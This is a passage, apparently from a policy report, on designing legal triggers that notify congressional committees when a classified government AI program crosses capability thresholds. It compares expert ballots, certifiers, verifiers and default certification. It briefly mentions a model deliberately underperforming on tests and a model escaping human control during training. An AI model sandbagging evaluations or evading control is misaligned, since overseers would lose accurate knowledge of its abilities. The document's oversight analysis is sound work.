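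Three yes votes can justify notice even when six experts vote no. Each yes is six times as likely after a crossing as without one (0.6/0.1), and each no is 0.44 times as likely (0.4/0.9). Together, the nine votes multiply the odds of a crossing by 6³ × 0.44⁶, or about 1.7. If the chance of a crossing was 10% before the vote, it is about 16% afterwards, well above the 5% threshold. With only two yes votes, it falls to about 1%, so on these numbers the trigger should be set at three.

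### When the experts share a boss

Colleagues don't judge independently. They read the same internal memos, depend on the same director for promotion, and usually know what that director hopes to hear.

Suppose that half the time experts feel free to report, and each reports a real crossing with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, the director has made it clear that a notice would be unwelcome, and the probability is 0.3. Each expert's average is still 0.6, so each looks just as reliable individually. But the three-vote rule now catches 77% of crossings instead of 97%, and the majority rule catches 55% instead of 73%. Almost all the misses come when the director is discouraging reports, which is probably when the legislature most needs a notice.

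A bigger panel wouldn't solve this. If 90 experts voted and notice required 30 votes, the catch rate would fall further, to about 64%, because only about 27 of the 90 would be expected to speak up under pressure. Shared excitement can cause false alarms in the same way, such as when the whole panel has just watched an impressive demonstration.

Making the votes more independent would help more. Members could vote in private before they discuss the question, and some could come from outside the director's chain of command. Classified programs also often divide the work so that each engineer sees only part of it. Nine people who each know one component might all honestly answer no, so the panel needs some members with access to the whole program.

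### Letters that superiors can't edit

The United States already protects expert judgment of this kind in its nuclear weapons program. It stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, according to Sandia Lab News. Michael Bernardin, a retired head of weapons physics at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains in the lab's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* that confidence in the weapons used to come largely from testing and now comes from an annual assessment.

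Congress first put this procedure in 50 U.S.C. 2525, then repealed that section and placed similar provisions in 10 U.S.C. 6117. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the heads of the three national security laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command to report separately on the weapons they are responsible for. Each laboratory head must use a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. The reports are due by December 1. By February 1, the Secretaries of Defense and Energy must send the President each report "without change", but they can add comments. The President must forward everything to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defense committees by March 30.

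Several of these features would suit an AI program. The letters are due every year whatever their authors conclude, so nobody has to take the risk of asking to write one. Superiors who disagree can say so in their own comments, and Congress can read both views. Each author must also identify anything that impairs their ability to judge accurately. In an AI program, this might be a model they weren't allowed to test, or one they suspected of underperforming on purpose. Everything is submitted in classified form, which answers the usual objection that the evidence is too secret to send.

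The nuclear timetable is much too slow to copy. A capability that doubles every 120 days would grow 1.8-fold in the 104 days between December 1 and March 15. The judgments can be older still. Mason (2021), writing as director of Los Alamos in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, says that the laboratory finishes its letter each September. An AI statute could give superiors seven days to add comments, after which the letters would go to the committees automatically.

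The nuclear law also has two gaps that matter more for AI. It protects the laboratory head's report from editing, but Congress sees the red team's findings only in that head's summary. In an AI program, the director may have the strongest reason to avoid a notice, so the committees should receive the panel members' ballots and reasons. The section also does not stop a superior from forwarding a letter unaltered and then punishing its author. A notice statute would need to bar reprisals and give panel members fixed terms.

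### Judgment on the three tests

Expert judgment is the least objective of the four triggers, because two equally qualified panels could look at the same model and vote differently. A rule that counts signed ballots is still fairly easy to apply, because everyone can agree that three of the nine members voted yes, even if they disagree about whether those three were right.

How well this trigger resists manipulation depends almost entirely on the procedure. If the law says "the Secretary determines", an official can avoid notice simply by making no determination. With random selection, private ballots, a fixed question and a low vote threshold, the program would have to pressure seven of the nine members to be sure of silence, and any of them might later talk. The program could also keep its own experts away from the model, but that would slow its work.

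Expert judgment can be the fastest trigger for an unexpected ability, since members can vote within days of seeing it. It is less reliably fast when the change is gradual, because people get used to a model that does slightly more each week. It would therefore work best as a catch-all for what the other triggers miss. At the defense laboratory, a monthly ballot asking whether AI now did most of the research would probably have produced three yes votes within a month or two, provided that some voters didn't work for the director.

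## Who certifies that a trigger has been crossed

Three yes votes on a panel of nine have no effect until someone counts them, declares that the program has crossed the threshold and notifies the committees. If the law doesn't say who does this, it would probably fall to the director of the defense laboratory, who approved the change that Congress would want to ask about.

### Four jobs

A notice depends on four jobs. Measuring means running the tests, adding up the compute or holding the ballot. Finding means comparing the result with the statute's wording and deciding whether the program has crossed the trigger. Signing means putting one's name to that finding and answering for it if it is false. Sending means delivering the notice to the committees.

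Laws often give several of these jobs to one person. Under S. 4656, the Secretary of Defense would decide which models count and send the notices. Executive Order 14409 has the NSA director both set and apply the cyber threshold. The yearly letters on the nuclear stockpile divide the work better, because the laboratory heads sign them and the President must forward them.

Measuring the capability takes technical skill and access to the model. Finding whether it crosses the threshold takes independence, because the threshold's wording nearly always leaves some room for argument. The signer should be someone who would know if the statement was false, usually the program head. Sending the notice takes only a secure channel, so the sender should have no discretion.

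Each job also needs its own deadline. If testers have 14 days, the certifier has five and the sender has two, the notice reaches the committees within three weeks.

Senior officials have the authority to do all four jobs, but they often have a stake in the answer. A program head may lose freedom of action after a notice, and a department secretary has a budget to defend. The record of one certification law from the 1980s suggests that even a president is not far enough above the program to be neutral.

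### How presidents read the word "possess"

In August 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred military assistance and sales of military equipment to Pakistan unless the President certified in writing, in the same fiscal year as the aid, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" (OpenJurist, *22 USC 2375*). The President also had to certify that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second a judgment, and argues that the amendment favored continued aid.

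The factual certification needed judgment too, because the amendment didn't define "possess". It didn't say, for example, whether a country possessed a bomb if it had the uranium, a working design and every part, but kept the parts in separate buildings.

President Reagan certified in October 1986 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The following week, the newspaper report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence that Pakistan had recently made dramatic progress toward producing a weapon. Administration officials considered the intelligence reliable. The certificate and the intelligence could both be right only if "possess" meant having a finished device, however close Pakistan was to finishing one.

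The same reading held in 1987 despite a dispute inside the government. By July, Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, believed that Pakistan had already violated an American "red line" on uranium enrichment. He thought the President's credibility required cutting off aid under a separate law, the Solarz amendment. In November, Secretary of State George Shultz nevertheless recommended certifying, as Adelman (1987) told the President in *Certification on Pakistan*. On December 17, Reagan (1987) informed Congress of the conclusion that Pakistan did not possess a device, in *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*. Intelligence analysts could estimate enrichment, but the test for certification didn't mention it.

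The administration had strong reasons to prefer the narrow reading, since Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, published declassified documents in which officials debated whether to enforce their own red lines. According to one arms control official, fear of upsetting relations with Pakistan may have led the State Department to influence the outcome of a nuclear smuggling trial.

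Certification stopped in 1990. Senator Larry Pressler later told the Senate that President George H. W. Bush "could no longer certify" that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and that Pakistan therefore didn't receive 28 F-16 aircraft it had ordered (Congressional Record, 1995). The law blocked the aircraft because there was no certification, so nobody had to announce that Pakistan had a bomb.

By then, officials considered the key components of a bomb enough to block a certificate, even without a finished device. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), a summary of a British diplomatic file, describes the position of Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official under Bush. He thought the President could not sign while Pakistan still had nuclear cores, the pieces of uranium or plutonium at the center of a bomb. Pakistan replied that domestic politics prevented it from destroying them.

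It is hard to tell how much of this change came from new facts and how much from a new interpretation. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in 1989, so refusing to certify did less harm to Washington's interests than it would have a few years earlier. But Pakistan's program had probably advanced too.

An AI program could also keep its parts in separate buildings. The defense laboratory might have a model able to do most of the research and, separately, software that lets a model launch experiments. The director could truthfully certify that no AI system "conducts" most of the research, and the laboratory could connect the two the next day. A better clause would require the director to certify whether the program could assemble such a system within 30 days from what it already has.

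### The 2019 dispute over an "urgent concern"

Having someone more independent decide whether a trigger has been crossed doesn't help if the person who sends the notice can overrule that decision. Michael Atkinson, then inspector general of the US intelligence agencies, was overruled in this way in 2019. An inspector general investigates an agency from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress.

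In 2019, the law let intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress through the inspector general, who had 14 days to decide whether a complaint appeared credible. The Director of National Intelligence then had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. On August 12, an employee complained that President Trump had used a call with a foreign leader to seek help for his 2020 re-election campaign. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire, on August 26.

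Maguire's office asked the Justice Department whether it had to forward the complaint. The department answered on September 3, a day after the seven-day deadline. In *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), its lawyers in the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint wasn't an urgent concern. The law covered serious problems in "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the director's authority. The lawyers reasoned that the President isn't part of the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call isn't an intelligence activity, so there was no duty to forward the complaint.

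Atkinson disagreed but considered himself bound. In a letter of September 17, he told the leaders of the House committee that he and Maguire were at an impasse (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He had asked for permission to reveal at least the general subject of the complaint, and Maguire hadn't given it. Atkinson wrote that the episode "may reflect a gap in the law".

In an October reply, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2019) argued that Congress had asked the inspector general to decide only whether a complaint "appears credible". The office said that Congress had given neither official the final say on whether a complaint was an urgent concern, and that every officer with duties under a statute has to confirm that its words apply. On that view, everyone in the chain can decide anew that the trigger hasn't been met. The council that represents federal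 inspectors general objected and warned that the opinion left employees uncertain about whether to file complaints, The Washington Times (2019) reported.

Congress did get the complaint through a different provision of the law, which required the inspector general to tell the committees about unresolved differences with the director. According to the Justice Department, that notice began the talks that led the President to release the complaint and the transcript of the call. A capability trigger should have a similar backup that requires the committees to be told about any dispute over whether the program has crossed the threshold.

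Congress later closed the gap, at least in the text of the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, the intelligence act for fiscal year 2022 gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The current text of 50 U.S.C. 3033, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, limits this authority to disputes "within the executive branch". The definition of an urgent concern no longer requires the activity to fall under the director's authority, the requirement on which Atkinson lost.

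A more recent case shows that this fix does little to ensure that complaints are sent to the committees. In May 2025, an employee filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had withheld access to classified information for political reasons. The inspector general's office at the time found that the allegation did not appear credible, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The employee could still go to the committees directly, but only after the director explained how to do so securely, and the law sets no deadline for the director to give those instructions.

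The complaint reached congressional leaders in February 2026, more than nine months after the employee filed it. In a letter that month (Senator Warner's office, 2026), Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, noted Gabbard's explanation that her acting general counsel had never told her about the requirement. They added that the complaint was heavily redacted and that her office had refused to supply the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege. Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* that Gabbard's office denied holding the complaint back.

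An AI capability that doubled every 120 days would grow almost fivefold during a nine-month delay. A notice statute should therefore make the certifier's finding binding on everyone who handles it afterward, and let them add comments but not reconsider it. The certifier should also send the notice to the committees and the department on the same day, so that no one else has to forward it.

The subject of a notice shouldn't be able to decide who handles it either. *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, the text of a parallel law, provides another route for complaints when an agency head has a conflict of interest, but it lets the agency head decide whether there is a conflict.

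### Could an inspector general certify an AI trigger?

An inspector general would have good access to a secret program. Under 50 U.S.C. 3033, the intelligence inspector general can see all records relevant to the office's duties, and high classification alone is not a reason to refuse. Twice a year, the inspector general must certify whether that access was full and direct. Committees would want the same statement attached to any finding about an AI program, because a finding that a trigger has not been crossed means little if the inspector was not allowed to see the newest model.

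Technical knowledge is a bigger problem. The law calls for an inspector general with ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management, public administration or investigations, and few people with those skills can judge whether testers put enough effort into eliciting a model's capabilities. But the office can hire outside experts, so the inspector general could base the finding on measurements that others took. This would work best if the trigger were a fixed score or a signed ballot, because the inspector general would mostly be checking records against the statute.

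The office's independence also has limits. The director can stop any review to protect "vital national security interests", but must give the committees the reasons within seven days. Only the President can remove the inspector general, and must explain the decision to the committees 30 days beforehand. These protections may not stop a determined president. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and that the administration put a hold on funding for their council in 2025.

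Even a finding that leads to disclosure can draw criticism for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) was still criticizing Atkinson's 2019 finding seven years later for relying on second-hand evidence and biased witnesses. An AI certifier's finding would be easier to defend if it relied on test logs, since anyone with clearance could recheck them.

### A testing office inside the executive

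The Pentagon has an office that evaluates weapons independently of their makers. Congress created this office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 amid worries that the armed services were too lenient with weapons they wanted to buy. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense.

The department can't make its final decision to put a major weapon into full production until the defense committees have the director's report on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The office's power comes from this requirement, which a program can't easily avoid. The weapon's manufacturer generally can't take part in the tests.

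An AI law could copy this by barring a step the program wants, such as giving a new model access to the laboratory's main cluster, until the committees have the test report. The program would then have a reason to finish testing quickly. As with the stockpile letters, the secretary could attach a rebuttal but could not withhold the report.

Budget cuts can still weaken such an office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He described the cuts as removing duplicated work. The director's legal duties stayed the same, but with half the staff, the office can observe and report on fewer tests. A similar cut would harm AI testing quickly, because new models arrive much more often than new aircraft. A notice statute could protect the testers with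 a separate budget line and a minimum staff.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would give this role to private organizations. AI developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to retain an independent verification organization. The Under Secretary of Commerce would license these organizations, and could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

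A verifier would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. A named partner would sign a certification that the report is accurate and complete and that the verifier has no conflicts of interest. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplement. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

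The bill also gives verifiers a reason to report problems. A verifier can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protections, but not if it had already identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. A licensed verifier would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, so losing the license would be its main worry. This should make verifiers lean toward false alarms rather than misses, which suits a duty to give notice.

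The bill is weaker on payment. It bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result of the separate yearly compliance audit, but it has no such rule for verifiers and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Even without a conditional fee, a verifier might be lenient to keep a client, because the developer would choose its verifier.

In a classified program, a verifier with no ties to the AI industry could still have a conflict of interest if it earned most of its income from the Pentagon. So the conflict rules would have to cover government contracts, and the agency that runs the program shouldn't choose the verifier. Congress could set aside a fixed sum for verification, and an official outside the department could assign verifiers at random from a list.

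Verifiers would also need security clearances from the government they would be checking. If clearing a new team took nine months, a program could train and retire a model before anyone outside had tested it, so the statute would have to provide for a pool of verifiers cleared in advance. Khan points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using classified knowledge in AI evaluations don't yet exist in usable form, and neither does a certified group of private assessors. Khan thinks a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess. One or two secret programs might not provide enough work to support competing firms.

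The verifiers' task would also have to change. Under the FRONTIER bill, they judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is largely a matter of opinion. Under a notice statute, they would only run specified tests and record the scores. Their reports would also have to go to the committees. Rep. Trahan's office says Congress would receive the Secretary's emergency orders under the bill, but the text doesn't require anyone to send Congress the verifiers' full reports.

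### Congress's auditors and automatic meters

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, would be better at checking old certificates than at issuing new ones. Its head serves a 15-year term, longer than any president's, and doesn't answer to the department that runs the program. The FRONTIER bill would have GAO report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. But GAO's audits usually take months, and it can't sue for records about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence.

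Some triggers don't need anyone to certify that they have been crossed. The defense laboratory's access-control software could send a message to the committees' secure system the first time an engineer lets a model start training runs without approval. Congress would have decided when it wrote the rule that this event requires notice, so nobody could delay the notice by withholding a finding.

A program could still avoid the meter by approving every request unread, or by running the model on a network without one. An inspector would have to test the meter regularly, and the committees would need a daily signal from it so they would notice if it stopped. A meter also can't show whether a cyberattack in a test was realistic.

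| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Independence | Clearance | Speed | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program head | Very good | Very little | Has it | Same day | Signing |
| Department secretary | Second-hand | Little | Has it | Days, if willing | Adding comments |
| President | Second-hand | Little when policy depends on the answer | Has it | Weeks or months | Adding comments |
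| Testing office in the executive | Good if it has enough staff | Moderate | Has it | Days to weeks | Measuring |
| Inspector general | Limited, but with wide access | Moderate, since the President can remove them | Has it | About two weeks | Finding and sending |
| Licensed private verifier | Good | Depends on who chooses and pays | Slow to get | Weeks once cleared | Measuring |
| Congress's auditors | Limited | Strong | Some staff, with limits on access | Months | Checking afterward |
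| Automatic meter | Only what it records | Strong if the program can't alter it | Can send a bare signal | Immediate | Finding simple crossings |

Since no candidate is good at everything, a sensible division would have the testing office or a cleared verifier measure the capabilities, the inspector general make the finding and send it to the legislature, and the program head attest that the records are complete. If inspectors general keep losing their jobs, a drafter might prefer to have a small panel with fixed terms make the finding.

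### Notice unless someone signs

All these arrangements still depend on someone reporting bad news. Under negative certification, the program head instead signs a statement on fixed dates that the program has crossed no trigger. If the statement doesn't arrive, the law treats the trigger as met, and the legislature is notified even though no one has reported a crossing.

The Pressler Amendment used this default. The default's main advantage is that an official with doubts doesn't have to accuse anyone or prove anything. If the laboratory's director thinks the model might have crossed the trigger but the evidence is mixed, the director can decline to sign. Under an ordinary notice duty, the same evidence would be a reason to wait.

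The amendment also put heavy pressure on the signer, because withholding a signature cut off an ally's military aid. Under a notice statute, a missing certificate would only lead to a briefing, so officials would have less reason to stretch the meaning of a word. The certificate should also be required much more often than once a year. If it were due monthly and officials had seven days to arrange a briefing, the committees would hear of a crossing within about five weeks, provided that the program head knew about it.

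A director whose staff hadn't tested the model could honestly sign the certificate, so it should list the date and score of each required test, every model's training compute and the latest ballot count. If a required test is overdue, the certificate should count as missing.

The most obvious objection is that an official who signs the same form every month may stop reading it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program has crossed a threshold. A careful director signs on time in 95% of months without a crossing, but only 20% of the time after one. The chance of a crossing is then about 2% if the certificate is signed and 64% if it is missing. A careless director also signs in 95% of months without a crossing, but signs 90% of the time after one. The chance is then still about 9.5% after a signature, so the committees have learned almost nothing.

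Random audits would help deter false certification. If each monthly certificate had a one-in-six chance of being audited, a director who signed falsely all year would have an 89% chance of facing at least one audit. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly put a material falsehood in a document that a statute requires someone to submit to Congress. But the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, so the risk of exposure before a committee might deter officials more than the risk of prison.

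Late paperwork would also cause false alarms. If each program had a 5% chance of filing late each month, one program would miss a deadline about once every 20 months, and ten programs together would miss about six a year. A two-day grace period would probably remove most of these false alarms. The committees would resolve each of the rest with a phone call or a short briefing.

The executive branch would probably also object that the President controls classified information. In its 2019 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel restated its constitutional concerns about statutes that make subordinate officials disclose classified information to congressional committees, but it didn't have to settle the question. An inspector general who sent test results to Congress over a secretary's objection would raise that question directly. A default notice mostly avoids it, because committee staff can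 see that no certificate has arrived. GAO, Congress's own auditor, could prompt a briefing with its findings but probably couldn't order an agency to act, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove.

A secretary could also ignore the deadline and then refuse the briefing. The committees would at least know that something was missing, which they would not know under today's reporting rules. But the Pressler Amendment worked in 1990 because the law itself stopped the aircraft, without anyone's cooperation. Congress often withholds part of an office's budget until an overdue report arrives, and a notice statute could do this automatically, for example by withholding a tenth of the department's headquarters funds until the briefing takes place. The money should come from headquarters rather than the laboratory,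 so that the penalty falls on the people who control the notice and does not stop research.

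## Combining the triggers in one clause and testing it

A program could easily avoid giving notice under any single trigger, so a drafter will probably want several. Hastings-Woodhouse combines three in a design for a US government project to build AGI. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list.

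The factor determines how often the compute reports arrive. In September 2025, OpenAI's safety policy called for new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, a project would produce six reports with OpenAI's factor, three with Anthropic's and two with Google DeepMind's.

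Quarterly reports can cover abilities that nobody thought to list, and capability reports can be sent before the quarter ends. But the list works only if it names the exact capabilities and the tests that detect them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Executive Order 14110, even while in force, never required companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. Until the science of testing improves, the design calls for very conservative reporting thresholds, well below the level at which the project would have to pause.

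The reports would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a team that estimates risk. For sudden discoveries, the design borrows from CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The NSA sent each message to every recipient at once.

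Staff and contractors who thought the project was taking a dangerous risk could use a dissent channel modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would review the case and try to settle it. The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and could appeal.

The board would consist of civilian experts on AI risk. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or block training at a new compute threshold and the use of a new model for specified kinds of research. A supermajority would have to agree before a model passed certain checkpoints, such as getting access to more systems or data.

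Congress would create this board but receive none of the project's reports. It might hear from the Defense Department's inspector general, but the Secretary of Defense sends those findings to Congress only twice a year. Adding the congressional committees would be easy, because an alert system that reaches every recipient at once needs only one more address. The committees should also receive the panel's decisions on dissents, since under the suggested design the panel's members would come from the project's own audit team.

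### Any trigger, all triggers, or one after another

A statute with several triggers has to specify how they combine. California's legislature tried two ways in SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed in May covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

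The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares the two versions in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The "or" version included capable models that needed little compute, while the "and" version excluded models that were cheap to train. As computing got cheaper, the final "and" version would have exempted more and more models, however capable. An "and" is especially risky for a notice duty because a program can avoid the duty by staying below just one threshold.

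The triggers can also work in sequence. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as the first filter. In a notice statute, crossing a compute threshold could trigger a duty to test, and the test results could trigger the duty to notify.

This sequence is a version of the "and" rule, because a model has to cross both thresholds before the committees hear about it. Its advantage is that a drafter can set the compute threshold very low, since crossing it only requires the program to do some testing.

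Suppose a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches 60% of models that have crossed and wrongly flags 20% of those that haven't, while a threshold of 10^25 catches 95% and wrongly flags 60%. Suppose also that tests catch 80% and an expert ballot catches 70%, and that each wrongly flags 5%. The table below compares the rules, assuming that errors are independent, one model in ten has crossed, and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The last column gives the average harm per model, counting one false alarm as 1.

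| Rule | Real crossings that bring notice | Other models that bring notice | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of compute (10^26), tests or ballot | 98% | 28% | 0.30 |
| All three of them | 34% | 0.05% | 1.33 |
| Compute (10^26), then tests | 48% | 1% | 1.05 |
| Compute (10^25), then tests | 76% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Compute (10^25), then tests, or the ballot alone | 93% | 8% | 0.21 |

The percentages are invented, but requiring all three triggers would do badly under almost any realistic figures, because every extra condition adds misses. The choice between the first and last rules is closer. If a miss did 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the "any one" rule would be better, with an average harm of 0.49 compared with 0.79.

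The errors might not be independent either. Officials who test a model carelessly may also choose voters who won't object. If the ballot caught no crossings that the compute and test sequence missed, the last rule would catch 76% of crossings instead of 93%. The statute should therefore put different people in charge of the tests and the ballot.

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below follows the last rule in the table and adds a trigger for research automation. A real statute would also need definitions and penalties.

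> **Illustration**
>
> (a) *Scope.* This section covers every AI model that an agency trains, commissions, holds or directs.
>
> (b) *Testing.* The program must notify the committees thirty days before training or acquiring a model whose total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, whoever supplied the compute. The program must test the model before internal use, after further training, and every 90 days.
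>
> (c) *Triggers.* A crossing occurs when (1) a score reaches its scheduled threshold, or testers cannot rule that out; (2) an AI system may choose experiments or start training runs without human approval; or (3) three of nine panel members vote that a model has a scheduled capability.
>
> (d) *Certifier.* The inspector general must decide whether a crossing has occurred within five days of receiving the evidence, and must notify the committees within two more days. No official may overrule this finding.
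>
> (e) *Default.* The program head must certify monthly that tests are complete and no crossing has occurred. A missing certificate counts as a crossing.

"Scheduled" refers to a classified list, attached to the statute, of capabilities, tests and passing scores. The panel votes by private ballot every month. Crossing the compute threshold triggers both the duty to test and an advance notice. Many of these notices will concern models that turn out to be harmless, but each could be a single page, and a government has few programs that could trigger one.

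### Five cases

Suppose the defense laboratory plans to train a model from scratch with 10^26 FLOP in a 58-day run. Under (b), the committees hear about the run 30 days before it starts, or 88 days before the model is finished. If testing then takes two weeks and a score reaches its threshold, the finding and notice take at most another seven days, so the committees learn what the model can do within 21 days of its completion.

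A program could still plan a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and extend it later. The clause doesn't set a deadline for notice in that case, so it should require notice as soon as the program expects to cross the threshold. It also doesn't require tests during training, although Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before training is complete.

As algorithms improve, equally capable models could also fall below the compute threshold and escape the duty to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed regulating frontier AI companies as entities rather than regulating individual models or uses. A notice statute could borrow this idea by requiring a program to test every general model it develops after one has crossed the compute threshold.

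A laboratory that acquires a company's model might do little training itself, but the clause also counts the company's compute. The committees therefore hear about the model 30 days before the laboratory takes control of the weights. The laboratory must then test the model before using it and again after training it on secret data.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has similarly broad wording about acquired models. It would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program, and it counts anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" such a system as a developer. But it applies only to systems for use in interstate or foreign commerce, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that stays inside a classified laboratory.

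The 30-day wait will cause trouble with open-weight models, which a laboratory can download in an afternoon. Officials would reasonably ask for an emergency exception, and the statute could let them download the model first and notify the committees within 48 hours.

Distillation is a bigger gap, because the laboratory could argue that the compute behind a company's large model doesn't count toward a small model trained on its outputs. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The illustrative clause should state that the large model's compute counts.

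A model's abilities can also jump after its main training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that such gains could undermine laws based on the scale of pretraining. Suppose the laboratory's model gets low scores in January. In February, engineers add reinforcement learning, which uses only 5% more compute but makes the model much better at hacking. No new compute notice is due, but the clause requires tests after further training, so the committees hear about the jump within 21 days after that training ends.

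Legislators might wait much longer if the jump came from better tools or longer reasoning, because neither involves training. The next scheduled tests could be 90 days away, and testing and certification could bring the total wait to 111 days. The monthly ballot could bring notice within about 37 days, but only if three members had noticed the change. The clause should therefore also require tests when a program gives a model important new tools or quadruples the computing power the model can use on each task.

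A laboratory could avoid the test required after further training by training its model a little every day and claiming that the training never ended, but the 90-day tests would still apply.

The gradual handover of research to AI agents is harder to date. Suppose in April the laboratory's engineers approve every experiment the model proposes, and in July they let it start experiments without asking. Trigger (c)(2) applies on the day they change the permission. If the access-control software sends the record to the inspector general that day, the committees hear of the change within a week.

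By July, though, the engineers may have stopped making any real decisions. In April, an engineer who approves 40 experiments in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the number reaches 400 by late June, that falls to 72 seconds, and the engineer is probably approving most of them unread. The permissions haven't changed, so (c)(2) doesn't apply. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if automation made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

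The clause could address this with a trigger based on review time, such as a median of less than two minutes per approval. The same software could record review times. Engineers could defeat this trigger by leaving each request open while they did something else. The monthly ballot would then be the main safeguard, and it would depend on panel members admitting that they no longer read what they approve.

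Finally, suppose the program stops testing. It finished its last tests on January 10, and the program head cancels the next ones, due on April 10, to free up computing power. On May 1 the head can't truthfully certify that the tests are complete. If no certificate arrives, the program counts as having crossed a threshold under the clause, and the committees must receive a notice by May 8, four weeks after the tests were due.

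The head could sign anyway, or run a quick test that satisfies the schedule but reveals little. A worse weakness is that the default works only for programs the committees know about, since nobody will notice a missing certificate from a program that has never sent one. The statute should make each department head sign a list of all the department's covered programs, and sign again whenever a program starts, closes or changes its name. A department head could still hide a program by leaving it off the list, but would then have signed a false statement to Congress.

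### Who may change the thresholds

Fixed thresholds go out of date, and whoever updates them can change how much the committees hear. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, a simple majority of the board could change the reporting requirements because that decision is considered reversible, while resuming training after a pause would take a supermajority. But a legislature may find it hard to reverse a looser reporting rule, because its committees would stop getting the notices that might show them the rule was too loose.

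Three pending bills give different people the power to change thresholds. Representative Obernolte and colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish the decision with reasons, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The text may still change. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the bill and for new language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

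A threshold that can only rise makes sense for private companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the 10^26 threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. Companies can also plan ahead if they know an official can't suddenly bring smaller models under the law.

In a notice statute, the same rule would let the executive reduce what it must tell Congress but not increase it. Even more oddly, the bill's criteria require the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which usually call for a lower threshold, but the Under Secretary has no power to lower it.

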